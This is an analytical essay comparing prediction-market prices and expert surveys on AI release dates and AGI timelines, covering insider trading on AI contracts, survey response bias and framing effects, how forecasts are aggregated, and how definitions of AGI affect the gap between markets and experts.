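The release of GPT-5.5 is a much clearer case, because several contracts moved together and the event soon followed. On April 16, 2026, Polymarket gave a 64% chance that OpenAI would release the model by April 23. A leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then suggested that the launch was close. By April 23, the odds had risen to 93% (Miller, 2026, *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*), and the odds of a release by April 30 had risen from 89% to 98.9%. OpenAI released the model on April 23, and all the contracts went to 100% (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*).

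The difference between the two contracts gives the chance of a release in the last week of April. It fell from 25% to 6%. Traders had already been fairly sure that the model would come out by the end of the month, so they had mostly learned about timing.

Traders also learned more than the 29-cent rise suggests. A 64% chance over seven days is about 14% a day, so with one day left and no news, the April 23 contract should have cost about 14 cents. It cost 93 cents, almost 80 cents more. This calculation assumes that a launch was equally likely each day, and the difference would be smaller if traders had always expected a launch at the end of the week.

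Information is a far better explanation for the 29-cent rise than one trader pushing up the price in a thin order book, because the release came the same day and the April 30 contract moved too. Such a trader could have moved a single contract this much. Miller notes that $930 was enough to shift the price by five cents, so a 29-cent rise might have cost roughly $5,400. It is harder to say whose information it was. Miller suggests that speculators were expecting a livestream when the price jumped by seven cents at 4:17 p.m., but an insider spending $1,300 could have caused the same jump.

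Public news can also cause a move that partly reverses. In early 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Polymarket's contract on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion that year fell from 90 to 76 cents and then recovered to 83, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A separate instrument tracking Anthropic's expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and was back at $550 billion a day or two later. Both markets moved the same way at about the same time, so a thin order book in one of them probably didn't cause the drop. *Mantic Monday* attributes the recovery partly to the fact that Anthropic seemed likely to win on appeal.

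Anthropic was also the subject of a forecast that appears to have failed. It released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access three days later after a directive from the US government. On June 16, a market put the chance that US users would regain access by June 22 at 61% (The Monexus, *When the model stops*, 2026). On June 24, traders were still betting on whether the model would return by August 31 (Orrery, 2026), so the earlier contract almost certainly resolved to No.

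The August contract rose 18 cents that day, to 93. Orrery labelled the rise "momentum up", which doesn't explain it. The approaching deadline can't be the cause, since it lowers such prices. Trading that day totalled about 60% of the money in the order book, which suggests that more than one stray order moved the price. News about the directive, public or private, is therefore the most plausible cause.

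### A 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) presented this as a risk that investors in AI infrastructure could not ignore, because people had bet real money on it. The article gave no resolution rule, trading volume or reason for the price.

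The missing rule is a serious problem because "pause" could mean many things. Anthropic might stop one training run for a day to fix a fault, or halt all training for months over a safety concern. A one-day stop seems unlikely to hurt chip and power suppliers, though the article claimed that a pause of any length would hit them first.

With 21 days left, a price of 40% implies a chance of 2.4% a day. At that rate, a pause within a year would be almost certain, which traders probably did not believe. They may have been waiting for a particular event in October, or the rule may have counted something minor as a pause. The price may also have been set by very little money.

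24/7 Wall St. advised readers to watch whether the probability moved materially before the month ended, but the price should have fallen a long way even without news. If the daily chance had stayed the same, the price would have dropped from 40 cents to 23 cents on October 20 and 7 cents on October 28. A price that stayed at 40 cents would have been a warning, because it would have meant traders thought the daily risk was rising.

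### Median dates on Metaculus

If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the median date should move about a year later with each year that passes without AGI, as the Kalshi ladder showed. If the date stays the same for a year, forecasters have raised their estimate of that chance.

By this standard, Metaculus users changed their minds a great deal between 2020 and 2024. The median forecast for the harder of the site's two main AGI questions was roughly 50 years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 it was around 2031. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year, the first forecast implies about 1.4% a year and the second about 10%.

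Some of this change came in bursts. In the spring of 2022, the median forecast for the easier question moved about a decade closer. In the same few weeks, Google published its language model PaLM, OpenAI showed its image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind introduced Gato, a system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. The forecasts moved closer again around the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

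Nobody trades on Metaculus, so a thin order book can't have caused these jumps. AI progress is the natural explanation, but when three systems appear within six weeks, we can't tell from the forecast which of them mattered. The crowd may also have changed. If a famous release draws in new users who expect AGI soon, the median date moves earlier even if existing users don't revise their forecasts.

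### Bets by people who may have known

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff about the dismissal, but the company did not reveal the employee's name or the trades.

The data company Unusual Whales told Wired that there were probably more cases of insider trading. Since March 2023, it had flagged 77 positions in 60 digital wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events, including the releases of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and a web browser. One wallet appeared in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its owner made more than $16,000 by betting that Altman would return, and never used it to bet again.

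Unusual Whales looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of its bet, among other things. An honest newcomer with a strong hunch can look the same as an insider on these measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 new accounts each place one large bet on an AI launch. Twenty belong to insiders, who all win, and 40% of the other 380 also win. Of the 172 winning accounts, only 20, or about 12%, belong to insiders.

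The bets on OpenAI's browser are harder to dismiss. In the 40 hours before its launch, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025?* records $899,200 traded over the life of a contract on whether the browser would appear in 2025. The wallets' bets equal about a third of that, although they may have used other contracts too. Thirteen strangers are unlikely to have had the same idea independently. They could have seen the same rumour, or one person could have owned all the wallets, but an internal leak is at least as plausible.

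The suspicious bets on GPT-5.2 were much smaller. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. Four winning accounts are weak evidence of a leak in such a busy market. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week at around the same time.

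On May 27, 2026, authorities in New York arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, and charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over bets on search trends, not AI. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), prosecutors allege in the complaint that he made $1.2 million by using Google's internal data to bet on its list of the most-searched people of 2025. He entered no plea at his first court appearance that day and was released on a $2.25 million bond. Google put him on leave.

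Google also said that Spagnuolo had found the material with a tool available to all its employees. If so, any of them could have made the same bet. A launch date or a set of test results may be visible to anyone with a company login, so insiders can include many more people than the senior executives traders often picture.

### Whether insiders make prices better

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, initially presented informed trading as a benefit. He told Axios in 2025 that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", a remark quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. This is a good argument if one only wants to know when a model will come out, because an employee who has seen the launch schedule can correct the price days before any journalist reports the date.

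But insiders reveal information only by moving the price, and they would rather not move it until they have finished buying. When Spagnuolo allegedly bet that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person, the price on Polymarket implied almost no chance of that. He had good reason to keep the price low while he bought. If insiders split their orders among many wallets, as the browser bettors may have done, other traders learn even less from each order.

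Insiders also make it expensive for anyone else to offer a trade. In an invented example, a release has a 50% chance, and a trader named Carla offers to buy and sell Yes shares. Of every 100 people who accept her offers, 10 know the answer and the rest buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, the 10 insiders and 45 of the others buy from her. If it isn't, only 45 of the others do. So when someone buys, the chance of a release is 55/(55 + 45), or 55%, and Carla has to charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money on average. By the same reasoning, she can pay no more than 45 cents for a share.

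Her spread is 10 cents with one insider in ten and 30 cents with three in ten. In the second case she charges 65 cents, so a careful outsider with good reason to put the chance at 60% doesn't buy, and the price never reflects what that person knows. The market then depends heavily on whether an insider turns up. Fear of trading against insiders probably also kept people away from the early contracts on Supreme Court retirements.

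Polymarket and Kalshi have both moved towards enforcement. Polymarket published new integrity rules on March 23, 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms* (2026). Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff search social media and employment records for links between a suspicious trader and the event. An employee who asks a friend to place the bet would be much harder to find.

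The case for tolerating insider trading is strongest for a launch that is days away, because some insiders know the answer and their trades make the price more accurate. The case is very weak for a contract on AGI by 2030. OpenAI's staff know more than outsiders about the company's current research, but they don't know what any laboratory will have built in four years, so their trades add little accuracy to the price.

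The announcement contracts are a partial exception, because a senior executive may be able to decide the outcome. Someone who controls whether a company uses the term "AGI" could buy Yes at 10 cents and then make the statement. With only about $9,100 in the order book, as in May 2026, the possible gain would be small compared with an executive's pay. A deeper order book would make the price harder to move, but it would also make this kind of cheating more profitable.

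## Auditing an expert survey and a market by the same checks

Attempts to explain a price movement often end in a guess about who traded. A survey seems easier to check, because it has named organisers, a published questionnaire and a list of the people invited. If markets really are harder to audit than surveys, that is a good reason to trust them less. A reader can test the claim by asking the same eight questions about each:

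- Who answered?
- Who could have answered but didn't?
- What exactly was the question?
- Did the question stay the same over time?
- Can outsiders see the raw data?
- Did people give their reasons?
- How did the separate answers become one number?
- Will anyone be able to score the forecast?

### Who answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

For the 2023 survey, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from papers at six leading AI venues. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, according to Grace and colleagues. A response rate of 15% is typical for a large survey of specialists, but it leaves a lot of room for error. If, hypothetically, 40% of respondents expected some milestone by 2040, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 91%, if they all did.

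The organisers tried to stop people's opinions from affecting who replied. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it also linked to earlier surveys. They tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and offered it to everyone.

They also used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of human-level AI. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the combined forecast may be slightly later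 than it would have been if everyone had replied.

This comparison can't detect differences of opinion that leave no public record. A researcher who deleted the email because she finds AGI forecasts silly looks the same as one who was busy. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, which is some reassurance that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But it also means most respondents were estimating the date of an event they had not studied closely, in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

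### Two ways to ask for a date

Chance decided which respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and which gave years for fixed probabilities, so the two halves of the sample should have given about the same forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

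| Form of the question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

People asked for a year typically put a 50% chance 20 years away, compared with 40 years for people asked for a probability. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years in the first group to 10 in the second. Grace and colleagues find the same ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them because the analysts pooled both groups.

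An even larger gap separated the answers to two questions that differed by one word. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This makes little sense if the two questions mean the same thing, since a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can presumably do a surgeon's job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

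The wording may not be the only cause. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when four particular jobs would be automated and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that would be so hard to automate could well have made them more cautious.

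Framing can matter even more when probabilities are very small. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but framing still changed their answers by a factor of two in their own survey.

The survey keeps its questions more consistent than the market does. Of the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, 32 had appeared in identical form in 2022. To keep results comparable, the organisers also kept an old mistake, asking about 40 years ahead for human-level AI but 50 for other milestones. The sample expanded from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the full group. Changes between surveys are therefore more trustworthy than the dates in any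 one survey. Researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and this shift is hard to attribute to framing because both surveys used the same mix of question forms.

### How the published curve was built

The published dates also depend on how the analysts turned each person's three points into a curve and averaged the curves. Adamczewski redid the analysis from the raw data and tested how much each choice affected the dates.

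He found the original analysis hard to repeat because an analyst had to run notebooks of code by hand, in an order that nobody had written down. His replacement, which AI Impacts plans to use for future surveys, is open source except for his proprietary method of fitting people's answers. He published the fitted curves so that others can check the later steps.

The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues used has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

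The choice of average matters more. The published curve uses the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, so a confident minority can pull it up. The mean probability respondents gave that machines would be able to do every occupation within 50 years was 25%, while the median was 10%. Using the median makes the early part of the curve lower and the later part steeper. Adamczewski uses the median, but describes his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

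His most consequential choice was to pool the answers on tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for occupations is close to the published 2116. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, because his method gives about the same median year as the original when he applies it to tasks alone.

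Adamczewski argues for pooling the answers about tasks and occupations because readers otherwise pick the date they like. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a date for full automation. Six reported only the date for tasks, one reported both, and none reported only the date for occupations. The objection is that if respondents took the two questions to mean different things, the pooled date of 2073 answers neither.

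The data can't show which date is best, but they do show that experts disagree widely. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. A headline that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" leaves out both this disagreement and the analysts' choices. Adamczewski could find both because the organisers had published everyone's anonymised answers.

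### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP, the monthly panel, has a lower response rate than the Expert Survey. Murphy and colleagues report that the organisers listed 4,013 experts as possible participants and that 280 of them, about 7%, completed at least one of the first three surveys. Some of the listed experts may not have been invited. The full panel is larger, at 339, probably because invitees could recommend other people.

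The respondents differed from the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while the share of staff from leading AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. The organisers corrected for this by weighting the answers. If they weighted for each trait separately, a respondent with ties to effective altruism would count half as much (14/28) and a laboratory employee 2.25 times as much (18/8), but the actual procedure balances several traits at once. Weighting left the main results almost unchanged, but it can't correct the bias if the laboratory staff who joined think differently from those who declined.

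LEAP's great advantage is that panelists explain their forecasts, so a reader can see what a disagreement is about. One expert thought that progress since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress by 2030, while another found the same few years "qualitatively immense". Experts wrote an average of 92 words per answer, and the organisers give prizes for the best explanations. The organisers also dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

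Murphy and colleagues misdescribed the panel's best-known result by presenting a forecast share of votes as the probability of an event. Their report, released on November 10, 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. But the question in the appendix asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

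A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), compares this to an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. In LEAP's case, two experts with very different views could both have answered 23%. The figures here are invented:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
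| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 40% |
| Panelists who vote "rapid" if it is | 95% | 50% |
| Panelists who vote "rapid" if it isn't | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share of votes for "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Experts A and B both answer 23%. Expert A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 95% of panelists to report it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't (0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 15). Expert B gives it a 40% chance and expects 50% of panelists to report it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't (0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 5). A reader can't calculate either expert's probability of rapid progress from the 23% without knowing what share of panelists that expert expects to report it in each case.

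The two quantities coincide in one special case, when an expert is sure that the panel will be unanimous and right. The vote will then be either 100% or 0%, so if she puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, the average vote she expects is also 23%. That is her best forecast if the organisers score her by squared error. If they score her by the distance between her forecast and the vote, her best forecast is 0%, the more likely result. But unanimity is hard to imagine on a question as vague as whether progress was "rapid".

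Some panelists probably answered with a probability anyway. The report's writers confused the two themselves, and the scenario descriptions ran to several pages, so a busy expert could easily have lost track of the question. The 23% may mix forecasts of a vote with ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report by December 2, about three weeks after its release. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the first version, which used the phrase "23% chance", are still online.

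The question's odd form makes sense, because no official statistic will show whether AI progress was rapid. A vote of the panel gives the organisers another way to score the answers. One of the report's authors defended this choice in a reply to the post but agreed to clarify the results. The same author was less persuaded by the complaint that respondents had no option for anything slower than the "slow" scenario, in which AI does half of all day-long freelance software jobs and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The author replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

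The error affected one question out of 18, but the published questionnaire is worth checking for the others too, because it shows which numbers the panelists saw. The report compares their forecast that AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030 with a current level of 4.1%, and calls this a fourfold increase. The panelists had seen an older estimate of 2%, so they were forecasting a ninefold increase.

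### The same checks on a Polymarket contract

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 is easy to audit in some ways. The rule is public, and so is every trade, with its time, size, price and the accounts on both sides. For example, anyone can see that one account spent $1,860 on No shares over three days in May 2026, as the price fell.

Outsiders can't see who owns a trading account. The owner could be an OpenAI engineer, an economist or someone running an automated program. They also can't tell how many people are trading from the number of accounts. The French trader who bet $42 million on the 2024 US election used four accounts, and wash traders have used hundreds. Kalshi's own staff can link its accounts to people, as their insider trading investigations show.

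The Expert Survey's organisers had a list of everyone they invited, so they could compare respondents with non-respondents. A market has no such list. People who don't trade may well differ from those who do, since someone who expects AGI to end the world, or who can earn more by owning AI shares, has less reason to bet on AGI. An analyst can't correct for this by weighting, as LEAP does, without knowing who the traders are and whom they should represent.

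Trades also come without reasons, so a contract's price doesn't show whether traders disagree about what counts as an announcement. When LEAP's forecasters read a question in opposite ways, the organisers found out and dropped it.

Combining the traders' opinions involves no analyst, which is an advantage, but the result depends on money. Suppose a trader has w dollars, gives the event probability p, and bets so as to make the average logarithm of her wealth as high as possible, a standard rule for cautious gamblers. At a price of c dollars, she will buy this many Yes shares:

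w(p − c) / (c(1 − c))

A negative number means she buys No instead. The market balances when these numbers add up to zero, which happens when c is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their money.

The five experts from the earlier example put the chance of a milestone at 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%. If one of them has $10,000 and the other four have $100 each, the market price depends on who has the $10,000. The price is 6.5 cents if it is the expert who said 5%, and 87 cents if it is the expert who said 90%. A survey would give an average of 37% or a median of 20% in both cases, because the opinions are the same.

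A survey analyst who dislikes the average can use the median instead, as Adamczewski did, because the data contain each person's own probability. A market's trade record doesn't include traders' probabilities. Someone who buys Yes at 13 cents and holds it presumably thinks the chance is above 13%, but their estimate could be 14% or 90%. Outsiders can work out exactly how the trades produced the price, but they can't find out what the price would have been if every trader had counted equally.

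### The case for markets

Markets do much better than surveys on scoring. The OpenAI contract will settle soon after the end of 2026, by a vote of UMA's token holders if people dispute the result. The Expert Survey's main forecast can't be tested for decades. Even in 2047, a forecast of 50% will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event has happened, so we will never learn much about the experts' skill from this one number.

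Some of the survey's milestones may be impossible to score. A narrower task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year "if they chose to". Nobody has to build the system, and there is no designated judge. If no laboratory builds a robot that can outrun the best humans over five kilometres, people could disagree indefinitely about whether one could have.

Traders also lose real money when they are wrong. The Expert Survey paid participants $50 whatever they answered, so a researcher who wanted to promote AI, or to alarm the public about it, could exaggerate without losing any money. A trader who exaggerates has to offer a favorable price to everyone who disagrees. That may cost only a few dozen dollars in a thin market, but it is expensive in a busy one.

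The same incentive discourages inconsistencies like those found in surveys. If one contract implied a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and another with the same rule implied 50% by 2057, traders could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Nobody earns money by noticing that two halves of a survey disagree. This argument is weaker for distant deadlines because traders have to wait longer to be paid, but they would probably notice a 17-year gap.

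Outsiders can also recompute almost everything about a market from its trade record without asking permission. Researchers used such records to discover that many dashboards had double-counted Polymarket's volume, and others used them to estimate the extent of wash trading. An auditor can follow an account across contracts to see whether its owner has usually been right, unless the owner switches to a new account. Survey data, by contrast, reach the public through the organisers. Grace and colleagues describe in detail how they cleaned their data, including removing 555 answers that gave a milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one. But readers have to trust that the anonymous answers came from the people on the list.

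Some survey forecasts are easier to score than the one for 2047. LEAP includes questions with deadlines as early as the end of 2025. In its survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. A question with a distant deadline can also resolve early. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and one accepted proof of that kind would resolve the question as Yes.

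LEAP's organisers plan to use such results to find out whether the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions have different long-term views. This would be useful, but it wouldn't prove that skill at predicting next year's benchmarks carries over to predicting AGI. Similarly, traders in a market may become very good at predicting whether OpenAI will make an announcement, but their record would be little evidence that they can predict when machines will be able to do every job.

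### What outsiders can check

The claim that markets are harder to audit holds for the people and their reasons, but not for the records or the outcomes.

| Check | Expert Survey, 2023 | LEAP | Polymarket contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Authors at six AI venues | Experts in four fields, with their traits | Accounts, not people |
| Who didn't | 85% of those contacted, compared with respondents on public traits | Most of the people listed, with weights to correct for known traits | Unknown |
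| Exact question | Public, in both forms | Public | Public |
| Whether it stayed fixed | Mostly, since 2016 | First repeated a question in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute | Usually, but the exchange can reword it |
| Raw data | Anonymised answers | Detailed summaries | Every trade |
| Reasons | Little beyond the numbers | Written explanations | None |
| Combining the answers | Outsiders can redo it by other methods | Weighted, by a published method | Automatic, and impossible to redo with equal weights |
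| Scoring | Decades away for the main forecasts, with no named judge | From months to decades, some of it by a vote of the panel | Soon after the deadline, under the contract's own rule |

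## Comparing market prices with expert opinion on the same question

Comparing a market's forecast with a survey's makes sense only if both answer the same question. To test whether the forecasts converge, meaning that the gap between them shrinks over time, both sources must forecast the same event, on the same dates, with the same kind of number, and at least twice. Hardly any comparison between markets and AI experts meets all four conditions.

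### Four conditions for a fair comparison

The hardest condition to meet is that the market and the survey cover the same event, because exchanges prefer questions they can settle with a press release, while survey questions are usually about what machines can do.

Opinions about AI can change within months, so market prices and surveys are harder to compare when their dates differ. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, saw a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would have AI researchers it preferred to the best human team. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now all thought this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They had changed their minds because of an outside estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical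 rate. Any difference between a market price from December 2026 and a survey from May would therefore partly reflect seven months of news.

The gap between two forecasts can look large in dates and small in probabilities. Suppose that in 2026 one source gives a median date of 2035 and another gives 2060, and that the yearly chance is constant within each forecast. The medians are 25 years apart, but the probabilities for the following year are about 7% and 2%, a gap of about five points.

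Comparing a market with an expert panel requires forecasts from two dates, because a small gap may be growing. Even then, the comparison can mislead, because a gap can shrink simply as the deadline approaches. In a hypothetical example, a market gives an event a 20% chance of happening within two years and a panel gives it 10%. If the event doesn't happen and nobody changes their mind, the forecasts three months before the deadline should be about 2.8% and 1.3%. The gap has fallen from 10 points to about 1.5, but the market's probability is still about twice the panel's. Converting both forecasts to yearly probabilities avoids this problem, since in this example they stay at 10.6% and 5.1% throughout.

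### Human-level AI: forecasts up to 2024

In January 2024, AI Impacts found that prediction markets and forecasting platforms gave dates between 2031 and 2038 for human-level AI. The median forecast in the Expert Survey of 2023 was 2047, which is 9 to 16 years later.

The non-survey forecasts in this comparison only loosely count as market prices, because they came from Metaculus, where nobody trades, and from two play-money markets on Manifold with relatively few bettors. The events also differed, since the Metaculus question was about passing a set of tests and the survey question was about doing every task.

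The experts' date is also less reliable than it looks. Framing alone moved it between 2040 and 2057, a range as wide as the gap itself. Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073, which would widen the gap to between 35 and 42 years.

Both sources moved towards earlier dates in these years, which is easy to mistake for convergence. In 2020, the Metaculus forecast for the harder AGI question was around 2070. The Expert Survey of 2022 had a median of 2060, so Metaculus users seem to have started out more cautious than the researchers. By the end of 2024 Metaculus was at about 2031, while the survey had moved only to 2047 by 2023. The two forecasts had crossed and were at least as far apart as before. (The dates of asking don't match well, so this comparison is rough.)

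Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, put more weight on the fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. They argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. They also conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

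*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the results of a newer expert survey by AI Impacts as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents answered in December 2024, so their opinions are now two years old. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Many of the same researchers would probably give different answers today.

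### LEAP's forecast in spring 2026

The eighth wave of LEAP, the monthly expert panel, is a better source for a comparison because it ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, close to the dates of several market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
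- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

As in the question on rapid progress, panelists were forecasting the panel's own opinion. They predicted whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a second definition, which requires a system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, so a panelist who had it in mind would give a later date.

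The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance, so each conditional chance has to be multiplied by 0.8 to get the overall chance.

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall median is about 2057, seven years later than their conditional median of 2050. This is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065, which makes the overall chance 50%. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047. Their overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2047, the same as the experts' by 2050.

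These results are approximate because the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 40%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances for 2039 are 25%, 10% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. Multiplying each expert's two answers first gives 10%, 8% and 57%, with a median of 10%. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

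### The gap between LEAP and market prices

In early April 2026, a few weeks before the LEAP survey, Kalshi's contracts implied a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030. LEAP's summary has no figure for 2030, but the experts' figure can't be higher than the 20% they gave for 2039. If the chance is the same every year until 2039, their figure for the end of 2029 is about 6%. It may well be lower, since their forecasts imply that the yearly chance rises from 1.6% up to 2039 to 2.6% in the decade after.

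The gap is therefore about 38 points, and would still be 24 points if the experts had assigned their entire 20% to the years before 2030. The market estimate is also higher for 2026. On April 27, during the LEAP survey, Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 cost 16 cents, while the same calculation for LEAP gives about 1%.

Known distortions in prices explain little of this. Kalshi pays eligible traders interest, so the wait for a payout could account for only about one percentage point. Le's correction for long-dated prices would lower 44% to about 42%.

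The choice of contract could matter more. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI is closer to LEAP's question, which also isn't limited to one company. The contract's price fell to 13 cents during April. If its deadline is the end of 2029, the gap would be only seven points, but the deadline is unclear, and the price was hard to reconcile with the OpenAI contracts.

### How much the definition explains

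OpenAI could announce AGI long before a system meets LEAP's definition. Let q be the chance that AGI by LEAP's definition exists before 2030, a the chance that OpenAI announces AGI by then if it does, and b the chance that OpenAI announces AGI if it does not. The price should then be

qa + (1 − q)b

Rearranging this for a price of 44 cents gives q = (0.44 − b)/(a − b). The table assumes that a is 90% and shows the probability q that traders would have to assign to AGI itself for different values of b. The values of a and b are invented, because they can't be worked out from any price.

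| Chance of an announcement without AGI (b) | Traders' implied chance of AGI before 2030 (q) | Gap with LEAP's 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 37 points |
| 20% | 34% | 28 points |
| 30% | 23% | 17 points |
| 40% | 8% | 2 points |

If traders thought OpenAI had a 40% chance of announcing AGI without having it, they could agree with the experts almost completely. A chance of 20% to 30% seems more plausible over nearly four years. The definition would then account for between a quarter and just over half of the gap, leaving 17 to 28 points. The remainder would be larger if another company were likely to build AGI first, because *a* would then be below 90%.

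In September, OpenAI's president said he personally thought the company had reached AGI. This suggests that its executives may be using a looser standard than LEAP's, which makes the higher values of b easier to believe. But traders in April did not know he would say this.

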